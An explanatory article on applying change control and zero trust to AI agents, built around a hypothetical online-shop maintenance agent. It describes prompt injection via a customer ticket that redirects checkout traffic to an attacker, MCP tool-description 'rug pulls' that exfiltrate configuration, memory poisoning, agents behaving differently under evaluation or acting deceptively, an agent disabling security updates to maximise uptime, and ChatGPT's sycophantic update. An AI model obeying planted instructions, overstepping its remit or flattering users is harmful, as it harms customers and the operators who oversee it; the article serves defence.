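# Applying Change Control and Zero Trust Networking to AI Agents

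## What change control, zero trust and AI agents are

Change control is the process by which an organisation decides who may alter a working IT system, when, and after what checks. Zero trust is a security design in which the organisation checks every request for access, even those from inside its own network. Both were developed for human staff and conventional programs.

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A company can let an agent read error reports, edit settings and restart servers without a person supervising each step. Change control has to cover the changes the agent makes, and also the changes people make when they install, update or reconfigure it. The agent also falls under zero trust because it needs access to other systems to work.

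### Change control

Vendors release patches, the business asks for new functions, and almost every change to an IT system can break something or open a security hole. ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect a service, even indirectly (quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*). The stated aim of change enablement is to make as many changes as possible succeed by assessing their risks, authorising them and managing the schedule.

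The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the process in more detail for federal agencies in *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, or SP 800-128 (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011). The updated version (NIST, 2021) divides a change into nine steps, from the request to its closure. An ordinary change at an online shop shows how they work.

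Suppose the shop runs its checkout on four servers. A load balancer, the machine that spreads customers' requests across them, regularly sends each server a test request and stops using any server that takes longer than two seconds to reply. On busy evenings, it drops healthy servers that exceed this limit, which makes the others even busier. An engineer wants to raise the limit to five seconds.

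She submits a request, and the shop opens a change record, which states what will change, who will change it, when, with whose approval and how to undo it. Someone then checks whether the change needs individual assessment, since the shop's procedures may exempt some changes or approve them in advance. This one needs assessment, so a colleague who knows the system analyses its security impact. He works out what the change involves, looks for known vulnerabilities, estimates how likely and how harmful an attack on them would be, checks whether the change weakens existing protections, and plans safeguards where it does. He finds no new way in for an attacker, but notes that a server that has really failed will now receive customers for three seconds longer. The team tries the new limit on a test copy of the checkout to confirm the analysis.

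The request and the test results then go to the people who can approve it. Once they agree, the engineer edits the setting at the scheduled time, updates the documentation and tells the help desk. Someone has to verify that the new limit is in place and that the checkout behaves as expected before the shop closes the request. NIST insists on this check because a change that looked harmless in analysis and testing can still cause trouble if someone implements it badly.

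The procedure depends on comparing the change with a baseline, the approved configuration of the system at a given point in time. People may alter the baseline only through change control. The shop's baseline includes the two-second limit, software versions, security settings and the way the servers connect. After the change, the configuration with the five-second limit becomes the new baseline. The shop keeps the old one so that it can restore it if the new setting causes problems (a rollback) and so that auditors can trace what happened.

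In NIST's guidance, changes are approved by a configuration control board, a group with a written charter that sets out its authority and voting rules. A small, low-impact system may need only two members, while a high-impact one may need at least three. Vendors can attend and give advice, but they do not vote. ITIL uses the name change advisory board. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's summary of the current version, ITIL 4, this board may offer expert advice on high-impact changes, while a designated "change authority" approves them. That authority can be a colleague who reviews the work or an automated test. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, allows either kind of board to review and approve proposals under its control on configuration changes, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces.

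NIST asks that at least one authorised person independent of the requester examine the change, whatever the size of the board. Under this separation of duties, the engineer can propose the five-second limit but cannot also approve it, unless the shop's procedures exempt that kind of change.

Not every change deserves this much attention, and ITIL therefore distinguishes three types:

- A standard change is a routine, low-risk change that follows a documented procedure. The organisation approves the procedure once and does not reassess each use. At the shop, restarting a service that has run out of memory might qualify.
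- A normal change goes through individual assessment and approval, with more scrutiny for higher risk. The new time limit is a normal change.
- An emergency change cannot wait, usually because a major incident is under way. If the checkout fails on a Saturday night, the engineer fixes it first with shortened approval.

NIST expects procedures for emergency changes to exist beforehand and the board to review each change as soon as is practical. The ITIL definitions used here come from version 4. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained* reports that the new version keeps the names of all 34 management practices, but revised guides are due in the second half of 2026, so the details may change.

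A written process does not stop people from bypassing it. NIST therefore pairs change control with access restrictions, which determine who is technically able to make which changes, and with monitoring, which compares the running system with its baseline. CM-3 also requires organisations to keep records of changes and review the related activity. For high-impact systems, it calls for automated mechanisms that block a change until the designated approvals arrive, so change control starts to depend on the access system.

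### Zero trust

Company networks traditionally relied on a firewall to keep outsiders out, and anyone who had logged in could reach a wide range of systems. An attacker who got inside could move easily from one machine to the next. Remote work and cloud services weakened this model further, because much of what a company needed to protect was no longer inside its network.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST as SP 800-207, assumes that an attacker is already on the network. It traces the idea to a US Defense Department design called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against relying on a network's outer boundary. It credits the name to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. Google started an early working example, BeyondCorp, after Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009. This internal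 programme removed the need for a privileged virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted tunnel through which remote staff usually enter a company network.

Rose and colleagues define zero trust by seven tenets, which they describe as an ideal that few organisations will meet in full:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs protection, whether it starts inside or outside the company network.
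3. The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with only the privileges that the task needs.
4. The decision follows a policy that takes current circumstances into account, such as the identity of the requester, the condition of the device, past behaviour and the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software, and trusts none of them inherently.
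6. It checks identity and permission before it allows access, and keeps re-evaluating both while the session lasts.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

The third tenet includes the principle of least privilege, which means giving an identity only the access its task needs, and only for as long as needed. However, a check "per session" may mean that the system verified the requester recently, rather than immediately before each action. That gap hardly matters when a person opens one admin page and makes one edit, but it matters more when software performs dozens of actions in a session.

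When the engineer opens the load balancer's settings from her laptop, she, the laptop and the browser together form what Rose and colleagues call the subject. Her request first reaches a policy enforcement point, a gateway that refers the access decision to a policy decision point, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine uses the company's rules and outside information to check that the user is really the engineer, that her role includes the load balancer, that the laptop has its latest security patches and that there are no signs of an attack. It then grants or denies access and logs the result. The policy administrator carries out the decision. If access is granted, it issues a credential for the session and signals the enforcement point to open the connection. If circumstances change, for example because malware is found on the laptop, the engine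 can revoke its approval and the enforcement point closes the connection.

The system trusts everyone in the zone beyond the enforcement point. Rose and colleagues compare this zone to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have passed the security check move around without further screening. The decision point cannot apply rules beyond its enforcement point, so the goal is to place enforcement points as close to each resource as possible and keep the zones behind them small.

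Zero trust limits the damage from a stolen password but does not eliminate it. An attacker with a human resources employee's computer and valid credentials may still be able to open the staff database, because the account has permission to do so. Zero trust would stop the attacker from moving on to systems the employee never uses, and it may detect an unusual pattern of requests. It is much less effective against misuse that resembles normal work. The decision point is also a target, because an administrator who can edit its rules could let anyone in, by mistake or on purpose. Rose and colleagues therefore want every change to its configuration logged and open to audit, which brings the access system itself under change control.

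### AI agents and the maintenance agent

A language model on its own produces text. An agent combines the model with instructions, tools, memory and a harness, which turn that text into action. The model generates the next step. The instructions are the standing text that sets out its job and what it must not do. The tools are the other systems it can use, each with a short description of what it does. Memory is information that the agent stores and reads again later, such as notes from an earlier incident. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that supplies its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

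These parts work in a loop. The harness gives the model its instructions, the task and the list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a single request to another system, such as reading a log. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. Many agents discover and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other cyber security agencies, notes that some agents can also create sub-agents and hand them parts of the task. The guidance describes agents as distinctive because they pursue loosely specified goals over many steps without continuous human intervention, and it calls such systems "agentic AI".

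In the running example, the online shop's operations team installs a maintenance agent to handle faults at night. The agent has access to four systems, two of which contain text that outsiders can influence.

| System | What the agent may do | Text from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Read tickets | Customers' complaints, which support staff paste in |
| Logs | Read entries from the servers | Parts of the requests that visitors send to the website |
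| Load balancer | Read and edit its configuration | None |
| Checkout and web servers | Restart services | None |

The agent has no access to customer records or payments, and it cannot edit its own instructions or permissions. On a typical night, it reads a ticket about a slow checkout and responds as an experienced engineer might. It finds in the logs that one server is out of memory, removes that server from the load balancer's rotation, restarts the service and puts the server back.

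### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The maintenance agent has to read tickets and logs to work, which creates a weakness that conventional software largely lacks. The model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that an agent finds in the material it reads and wrongly treats as instructions.

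A customer might write to complain about a slow checkout and add a paragraph claiming that the operations team has moved the checkout to a new address, where maintenance software should send traffic. A support employee pastes the message into a ticket. The agent reads it and edits the load balancer, and customers now type their card details into the attacker's machine. The attacker didn't need to steal a password, because the agent used its own identity to make a kind of change it makes every night, on a system it is allowed to edit.

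This is also an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a more privileged program to use a permission they lack. Here, the customer lacks permission to edit the load balancer, which the agent has. The confused deputy problem often occurs together with prompt injection, but prompt injection is a way of getting instructions to the agent, while the confused deputy problem is a mismatch between the authority of the person asking and that of the program acting.

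The mismatch can arise without any hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider openly asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions might well let this request pass. To refuse it, the system would have to check who is asking and what that person is allowed to do.

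In 2020, before language-model agents came into use, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker has no right to perform. They also warned that such software often has to provide weaker proof of its identity than a person does, for example a simple access key instead of multifactor authentication. Language models make the problem worse, since anyone who can get the agent to read a sentence can attempt the trick.

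### Assumptions that agents strain

Change control and zero trust both depend on assumptions about the people and programs that use them. Few organisations write these assumptions down, because until recently they were mostly true.

One assumption is that changes arrive at human pace. The shop's board can meet once a week because its engineers submit only a few requests. If the maintenance agent edited the load balancer every ten minutes, it would make 144 changes a day, or about a thousand between meetings. Sending each one to a person for a quick decision can cause approval fatigue, in which reviewers approve without reading. The agencies similarly note that agents can outpace monitoring. Speed is the least novel of the difficulties, though, because software teams that release many times a day faced it years ago. ITIL 4 responded by encouraging peer review and automated tests in place of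 a central board.

Change control also depends on the requester behaving the same way each time. A standard change is safe to approve in advance because everyone knows what it consists of. A restart script, for example, does the same thing on every run. The maintenance agent, however, may respond to full memory by restarting the server on Monday and by removing it from rotation on Tuesday. As the Australian Signals Directorate explains, agents can act differently on prompts that appear identical, because the model's output has a random element and the surrounding text and conditions vary. Approving "the agent fixes memory problems" therefore means approving a range of possible actions rather than a fixed procedure.

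Under change control, an approved system is also expected to stay the same. A baseline captures software versions and settings, which determine behaviour closely enough for most systems. An agent's behaviour also depends on its memory, the descriptions of its tools and whatever it reads during the task. Its tools can also load new packages while they run. Testing gives less assurance than usual because agents may behave differently during evaluation, the agencies warn, so an agent that passes a test may not act the same way in production.

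The most serious problem is with zero trust. Its checks establish who is making a request and whether they have permission, and in practice organisations assume that an authenticated party acting within its permissions is acting as intended. Malicious employees have always broken this assumption, but they are a small minority with something to lose. An agent can break it because of one sentence in a ticket, even if nobody in the company means any harm. It can also break it without an attacker. The agencies describe an agent with the goal of maximising uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots. If its role includes managing updates, a check on identity and role alone would allow this. Stronger proof of identity, which Rose and colleagues still called an open issue for software agents in 2020, would show which agent acted, but not whether the action was sensible.

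### The joint guidance of May 2026

Governments have begun to address these problems together. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from five countries wrote it: CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and its recommendations are not binding.

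The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals its identity. Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as a system that checks permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways, act deceptively or follow an attacker's instructions. Structural risks arise because agents, tools and outside components are connected, so one failure can spread to the rest. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to find out what an agent did and why, because its logs are long and fragmented and several agents contributed to the result. The categories overlap. The redirected checkout, for example, involves an attacker's instruction, a permission broad enough to carry it out, and a log that looks like ordinary maintenance. The agencies illustrate the categories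 with hypothetical scenarios, so the guidance is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. Their main advice on method is to manage these systems within established security frameworks rather than build a separate discipline. They name zero trust and NIST's guidance on it, and they recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and permission at each request. They also recommend versioning and rollback, both familiar from change control. They concede that existing frameworks will need adjusting, because governance mechanisms designed for people do not always translate well to autonomous agents and the relevant standards are immature.

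Until standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The maintenance agent only partly fits this advice. Reading logs is low-risk if they hold nothing sensitive, and restarting one of four servers probably is too. Editing the load balancer is riskier because one wrong line could take the whole shop offline or send its customers elsewhere. The agencies want human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, and they give system resets as an example. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work before using an agent. If the shop's only recurring fault were a service that runs out of memory, a short script that restarts it would be safer.

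## Controlling changes to the agent itself

An agent's baseline is longer than an ordinary server's, and outsiders control several parts of it. For the maintenance agent it has seven parts.

| Part | Who can change it | Would the shop notice? | How to pin or record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The model's provider, or the shop if it picks another version | Not reliably, if the provider updates the model under the same name | Request a dated version and log it with every run |
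| Instructions | The operations team, and the harness vendor if it adds text of its own | Yes for its own text, often not for the vendor's | Keep the text in version control |
| Harness code | The shop's developers, or a vendor through updates | Only if it has switched off automatic updates or logs them | Fix the release number |
| Tool list and descriptions | The shop chooses the tools, but whoever runs a tool writes its description | Rarely, without a comparison | Store the approved text and compare it at each connection |
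| Permissions | Administrators of the four systems | Only if someone reviews them, since a role can gain rights indirectly | Export them regularly and compare |
| Retrieval sources | Staff, customers and website visitors | No, because new text arrives all day | Fix the list of sources and log what the agent read |
| Memory | The agent | No, unless someone reads it | Save dated copies and log the origin of each note |

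Retrieval sources are the documents an agent searches while it works. In this case, they are the tickets, the logs and some repair guides that the team keeps in the ticket system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, also counts changes to safeguards, such as input filters, and to human oversight. The shop should therefore record its filters and who supervises the agent at night.

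The shop can keep the first five parts unchanged between releases, but not the tickets, logs or memory. It therefore approves the sources of that text and keeps a record of its contents.

Much of the rest can be kept in a text file. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their own platform for running agents, where a team defines an agent's instructions, model, tools and resource limits as code. A new sentence in the instructions appears as a changed line, which a colleague can review like any other edit. Changing settings on a vendor's website leaves no such line to review.

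### When the provider updates the model

The shop's harness sends text to a language model on the provider's computers and specifies the model by name. If that name always refers to the newest version, the agent's behavior can change with nothing in the shop's change records to explain it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. OpenAI did not announce the last of them in advance, and it admits that its release notes lacked detail.

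A business that calls a model through a programming interface (API) can often request a dated version instead. This only postpones the change, since providers eventually retire old models, so the shop should test the successor well before the old version is retired. If the provider offers no dated version, the shop can run a few familiar tickets every night and compare the results. That would reveal a sharp decline in performance, but a modest one would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

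Pinning the model also leaves the harness, the software around it, free to change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a series of faults in 2026 to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and two related products. The company's API was unaffected. A customer who had pinned the model version but accepted every harness update could still have received the faults.

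### When a tool changes its description

The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a description works much like an extra line of instructions. Suppose the shop searches its logs through an MCP server that an outside company runs. The shop approved a tool that "searches server logs by word or time". A month later, the company adds an instruction to the description telling callers to attach the current load balancer configuration to each search. The agent complies and sends the shop's configuration to the company every night. Security specialists call such a change after approval a "rug pull".

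*MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, by the security vendor SecureW2, explains why a change to an approved tool is hard to notice. When an agent asks an MCP server for its tools, the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. The basic standard includes no fingerprint or signed version number that the agent's side could use to check that this text is still the approved version. The agent's side has to keep its own copy for comparison, and most MCP software does not.

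One remedy is the open-source program *mcpseal*. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes, for each approved tool definition and saves the hashes in a file that the team stores with its code. If a definition no longer matches its hash, the program blocks the call. Even a harmless rewording can therefore disable the log search overnight, so the agent needs a person to contact when that happens.

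Harmless rewordings of tool descriptions are common. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes a routine package update that rewords three descriptions and triggers an alarm for each. It proposes queuing a changed description for re-approval if the tool's version number has also changed, and alerting someone immediately if it has not. This reduces unnecessary alarms, but an attacker can raise a version number as easily as a developer can, so whoever handles the queue has to read the new text. A matching hash proves little about the program behind the description, because the company can change the program without changing the description.

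Nobody knows how often attackers do this. As of April 2026, PolicyLayer, another vendor, had found working demonstrations but no confirmed attack on a production system. Even an innocent rewording can affect which tool an agent chooses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents tend to choose tools with more persuasive descriptions. They recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language, and a list of approved tools and versions that the organisation rechecks regularly.

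### When the agent writes its own memory

An agent's saved notes can change its behavior even when its model, instructions and permissions are exactly as approved. For example, the maintenance agent restarts a checkout server, which fails three of the load balancer's test requests and then recovers. The agent saves a note: "Server 3 fails its tests after a restart, ignore them." Two weeks later the server fails and doesn't recover, but the agent puts it back into rotation because of the note. An attacker could exploit this by writing an instruction in a support ticket. If the agent copies the instruction into its memory, it can still influence the agent after support staff have closed the ticket.

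Letting the agent record observations on its own but only propose rules is more workable than sending every note to a person, which would lead to approval fatigue. For example, the agent may record that server 3 restarted at 02:14 and recovered after 40 seconds, with the source and an expiry date. "Ignore failed tests" is a rule about future conduct and belongs in the instructions, so the agent can only propose it, and the team treats it as a normal change. The model will sometimes confuse the two. Fixed fields for the server, time, action and result leave less room for a rule than free text does, but someone should still read a sample of the notes.

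Memory also complicates rollback. On the platform that Benkovich and Valkov built, an agent's process stops after five idle minutes by default, but its stored files remain, and the platform reattaches them when the next message arrives. If the team has changed the agent's definition by then, the new version starts with the old files. This lets the agent resume its work, but rolling back its instructions leaves its memory unchanged. The shop should copy the memory at each release and test a new version with both that copy and an empty memory. Restoring the copy would delete every useful note written since, but if the shop knows where each note came from, it can delete only the suspect ones.

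### Releasing a new version

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the model, so the shop has to move the agent to the successor. The team must first decide how closely to review the change. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends classifying every change to an agent by technical scope (instructions, tools, model or architecture) and by business impact. A rewording with no effect on the business can pass quickly, whereas a new tool with legal consequences gets a full review. AWS warns that teams bypass a process that is too burdensome and create an unofficial one with no records. It also suggests a periodic review, for example every quarter, because the business can change while the agent stays the same. If the shop has banned restarts during sales since the agent's instructions were written,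 those instructions are out of date.

A new model affects everything the agent does, so the shop takes the full route:

1. **Versioned definition.** The team enters the new model in the agent's definition, changes nothing else and gives the result a version number. It keeps the old definition and a copy of the memory. If it rewrote the instructions at the same time, it could not tell which change had caused a difference.
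2. **Regression tests.** These check that tasks which worked before still work. Both versions handle the same past tickets on a test copy of the checkout. The team scores the final state of the servers rather than the agent's explanation, and includes tickets with planted instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise varying the conditions too, such as which tools are available and whether other agents are present.
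3. **Limited release.** The new version first reads live tickets and proposes actions without carrying them out. It then handles a small share of the tickets, while the old version handles the rest. (The staged rollout of the changes an agent makes to other systems is a separate matter.)
4. **Comparison.** The team compares success rates, restarts per ticket and requests for human help over the same weeks. It sets the acceptable limits beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.
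5. **Rollback.** If the new version falls outside the limits, the team restores the old definition and, if necessary, the old memory. This does not undo edits that the agent has already made to the load balancer.

Rollback works only if someone has tested it and has permission to use it. *Control 2.3*, from a set of controls for AI agents at US financial firms, requires changes to customer-facing agents to have a tested rollback and approval from the change board and the compliance department, with a 48-hour review period. Three roles, including the security administrator, may roll back immediately without prior approval if they document it within 24 hours. The same arrangement makes sense for the shop, where the night engineer should be able to restore a version the board has already approved but not introduce a new one alone.

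### How many test runs a comparison needs

Since the model's output varies, one test run shows only one of many possible results. Suppose the old version handles 95% of tickets correctly and the new one 90%. The new version fails twice as often, but it still passes a single run 90% of the time and ten in a row about 35% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of runs per version, *n*, needed to tell two success rates apart:

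$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average, here 92.5%. The *z* values set the tolerance for error. The first is 1.96 for a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means the team accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good versions. The second is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means the team would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The sum in brackets is 0.730 + 0.312 = 1.042. Its square, 1.086, divided by 0.05² gives 434.4, so the shop needs 435 independent runs of each version.

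The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. Detecting a fall from 95% to 80% takes 76 runs per version, while detecting a fall to 92% takes about 1,060. A small team with a few dozen tests can therefore catch little besides a badly broken release.

The required number of runs also depends on whether they are independent. A shop that runs each of 29 past tickets 15 times has 435 runs, but repeated runs of one ticket tend to end the same way, so new tickets help more than repeats. To correct for this similarity, statisticians multiply the required number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per ticket and *ρ* measures how similar those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.2, the factor is 3.8 and the requirement rises to about 1,650 runs per version. With *ρ* at 1, the 435 runs provide only as much information as 29 independent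 runs.

Giving both versions the same tickets can reduce the number of tickets needed, because a difficult ticket is usually difficult for both. Suppose each version handles each ticket once. If their successes and failures were unrelated, the outcomes would differ on 14% of tickets. If they differ on only 7%, about 220 tickets are enough, provided the team analyses the two results for each ticket as a pair.

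An agent with a good success rate can still occasionally cause a disaster, such as taking all four servers out of rotation. After 435 runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or roughly one a week at 20 tickets a night. Removing the permission that makes such an error possible is safer than relying on tests.

### Two faulty releases

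On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

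The update passed OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to launch because the evaluation and user results were positive. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

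More test runs would probably not have helped. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a small test group can supply plenty of data. The comparison measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can raise that score. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates. It also planned an early trial for volunteers.

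The faults in Claude Code came from the harness and its instructions. Anthropic identified three changes in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on an answer, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, and it accepted the trade-off. Users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
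- On 26 March, it released an optimisation that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later step, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. In combination with other changes to the instructions, this made the agent's code worse. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

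The second fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic staff. It occurred only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The third got past several weeks of testing. Anthropic found it only by removing the instructions line by line and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

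Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to have more staff use the same version as customers. Changes that might reduce quality will also have a waiting period and a gradual release. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) objects that developers need information during an incident, rather than a detailed explanation weeks afterwards. Anthropic did explain the first change to users within the program, so the complaint that it degraded the product "silently" is only partly fair. The criticism of the delay stands, because a company whose agent became erratic in late March would have searched its own systems for the cause.

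Both accounts come from the companies responsible, and both describe large test suites that missed faults users later reported. The shop will have far fewer tests than either company, so it should rely more on a limited release and a quick rollback.

### Changes planned in advance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates routine updates to high-risk systems from changes that need new evidence. These systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the legal requirements. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains that this means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it becomes the provider of the modified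 system and takes on the provider's duties.

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This is much like approving a standard change in advance. The rule could suit an agent's memory if someone can specify beforehand how far the memory may alter the agent's behaviour.

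It is less clear what happens when a vendor replaces the model inside a high-risk product. According to CERRE, that depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update, which gives providers a reason to define anticipated updates broadly. Advance planning may also miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. A planned update improves the scores, but the second system now receives inputs it was never validated on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

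In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The maintenance agent almost certainly falls outside both groups.

### Wider permissions and more autonomy

CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include new functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. The shop should take such changes just as seriously, even though the Act does not require it to. If the agent has restarted services reliably for three months, a manager may want to let it edit the load balancer without asking. The software would be the same, but the possible damage would be much greater, and successful restarts are little evidence that the agent will edit the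 load balancer reliably. The wider permission needs its own change record and tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and independence in each phase. Continuous evaluation should determine when to extend or withdraw that access and independence. Agents must not be able to modify their own privileges. The guidance does not specify how much evidence each phase requires.

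*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an open specification presented by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, fills this gap with four levels named after job titles.

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum time at the level before | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | None | None |
| Junior | Propose actions, and carry them out after approval | 2 weeks | None |
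| Senior | Act within set limits and notify people | 4 weeks | Over 95% |
| Principal | Act alone within its domain and refer unusual cases to people | 8 weeks | Over 99% |

An agent moves up a level only if it passes five gates: performance, security validation, business value, a record free of critical incidents, and approval by named people. At the top level, any significant incident automatically demotes the agent.

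These thresholds are useful starting points, but they are weaker than they look. The framework sets weeks and percentages without a minimum number of actions. An agent whose proposals deserve approval 90% of the time has a 12% chance of a perfect score if it makes only 20 proposals in four weeks. At the Junior level, accuracy means the share of proposals that reviewers accept, which is a poor measure if reviewers have stopped reading them. The Cloud Security Alliance itself lists approval fatigue as a risk at this level. Its supporting case, an unnamed healthcare IT team that approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations unchanged, has the same weakness.

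The framework requires penetration testing for promotion to Senior, but it doesn't require adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to mislead the agent, until promotion to Principal. That is late for an agent like the shop's, because a Senior agent already acts without prior approval. The maintenance agent reads text from customers, so the shop should test it with planted instructions before it restarts anything on its own.

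The shop can also assign levels to individual actions rather than to the whole agent. Restarts of a single service might reach the Senior level while load balancer edits remain proposals. The permissions have to match, because an agent that is only supposed to propose edits can still make them if its credential allows it. In case it has to lower a level, the shop keeps the earlier permissions ready to restore and makes sure an engineer is available to do the work by hand on the night the agent loses the newer ones.

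## Deciding which of the agent's changes need approval

The maintenance agent makes many small changes in a night, and the shop has to choose which ones a person should approve. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they leave the scale to each organisation.

### Sorting actions by risk

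Impact is the damage an action could do in the worst realistic case, such as how many customers could no longer pay. Likelihood is how often the agent gets this action wrong, which the shop can estimate from tests and past records. If the agent has rarely performed the action, the shop should assume a high error rate. Reversibility depends on whether the consequences can be undone, as well as the setting itself. An engineer can restore a line in the load balancer's configuration within seconds, but cannot take back card details that customers have already sent to an attacker.

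An action can be a standard change if its worst case is small, the organization can recover quickly and a written procedure sets its limits. Otherwise it is a normal change, or an emergency change if waiting for the usual approval would do more damage than a hasty decision. Reading logs changes nothing, so the agent needs permission to read them but no change approval.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error | Can the shop undo it? | Class |
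|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service on a server that is out of rotation | Low, since no customers are using it | Low | There is little to undo | Standard |
| Take one server out of rotation while the other three are healthy | Low | Moderate, since the agent may pick the wrong server | Yes, in seconds | Standard |
| Raise the load balancer's time limit from two to five seconds | Moderate, since customers may reach a failed server | Moderate | Yes, in seconds | Normal |
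| Send checkout traffic to a new address | Very high, since an attacker could collect card details | Low on most nights, high if a ticket contains planted instructions | The setting yes, the theft no | Normal, with the most scrutiny |
| Restart all four checkout servers during an outage | High, though the checkout is already down | Moderate | No, payments in progress may be lost | Emergency |
| Take out a second server before the first is back | High on a busy evening | Moderate | The setting yes, the lost sales no | Normal |

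The last row is a sequence of two actions, each harmless on its own. Suppose each of the four servers runs at 60% of its capacity on a busy evening. With one server out, the other three run at 80%. With two out, the remaining two would have to run at 120%, so they would slow down, fail the load balancer's test requests and drop out as well.

The second removal is the same kind of command as the first, so a list of approved commands would allow both. The standard change therefore needs a condition on the system's state, such as that three healthy servers remain in rotation afterwards. The condition has to cover everyone who can edit the load balancer, because two agents that each remove one server cause the same outage. The agencies warn that agents can chain actions in unexpected ways and turn minor errors into major problems.

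### Who sets the classes and who approves

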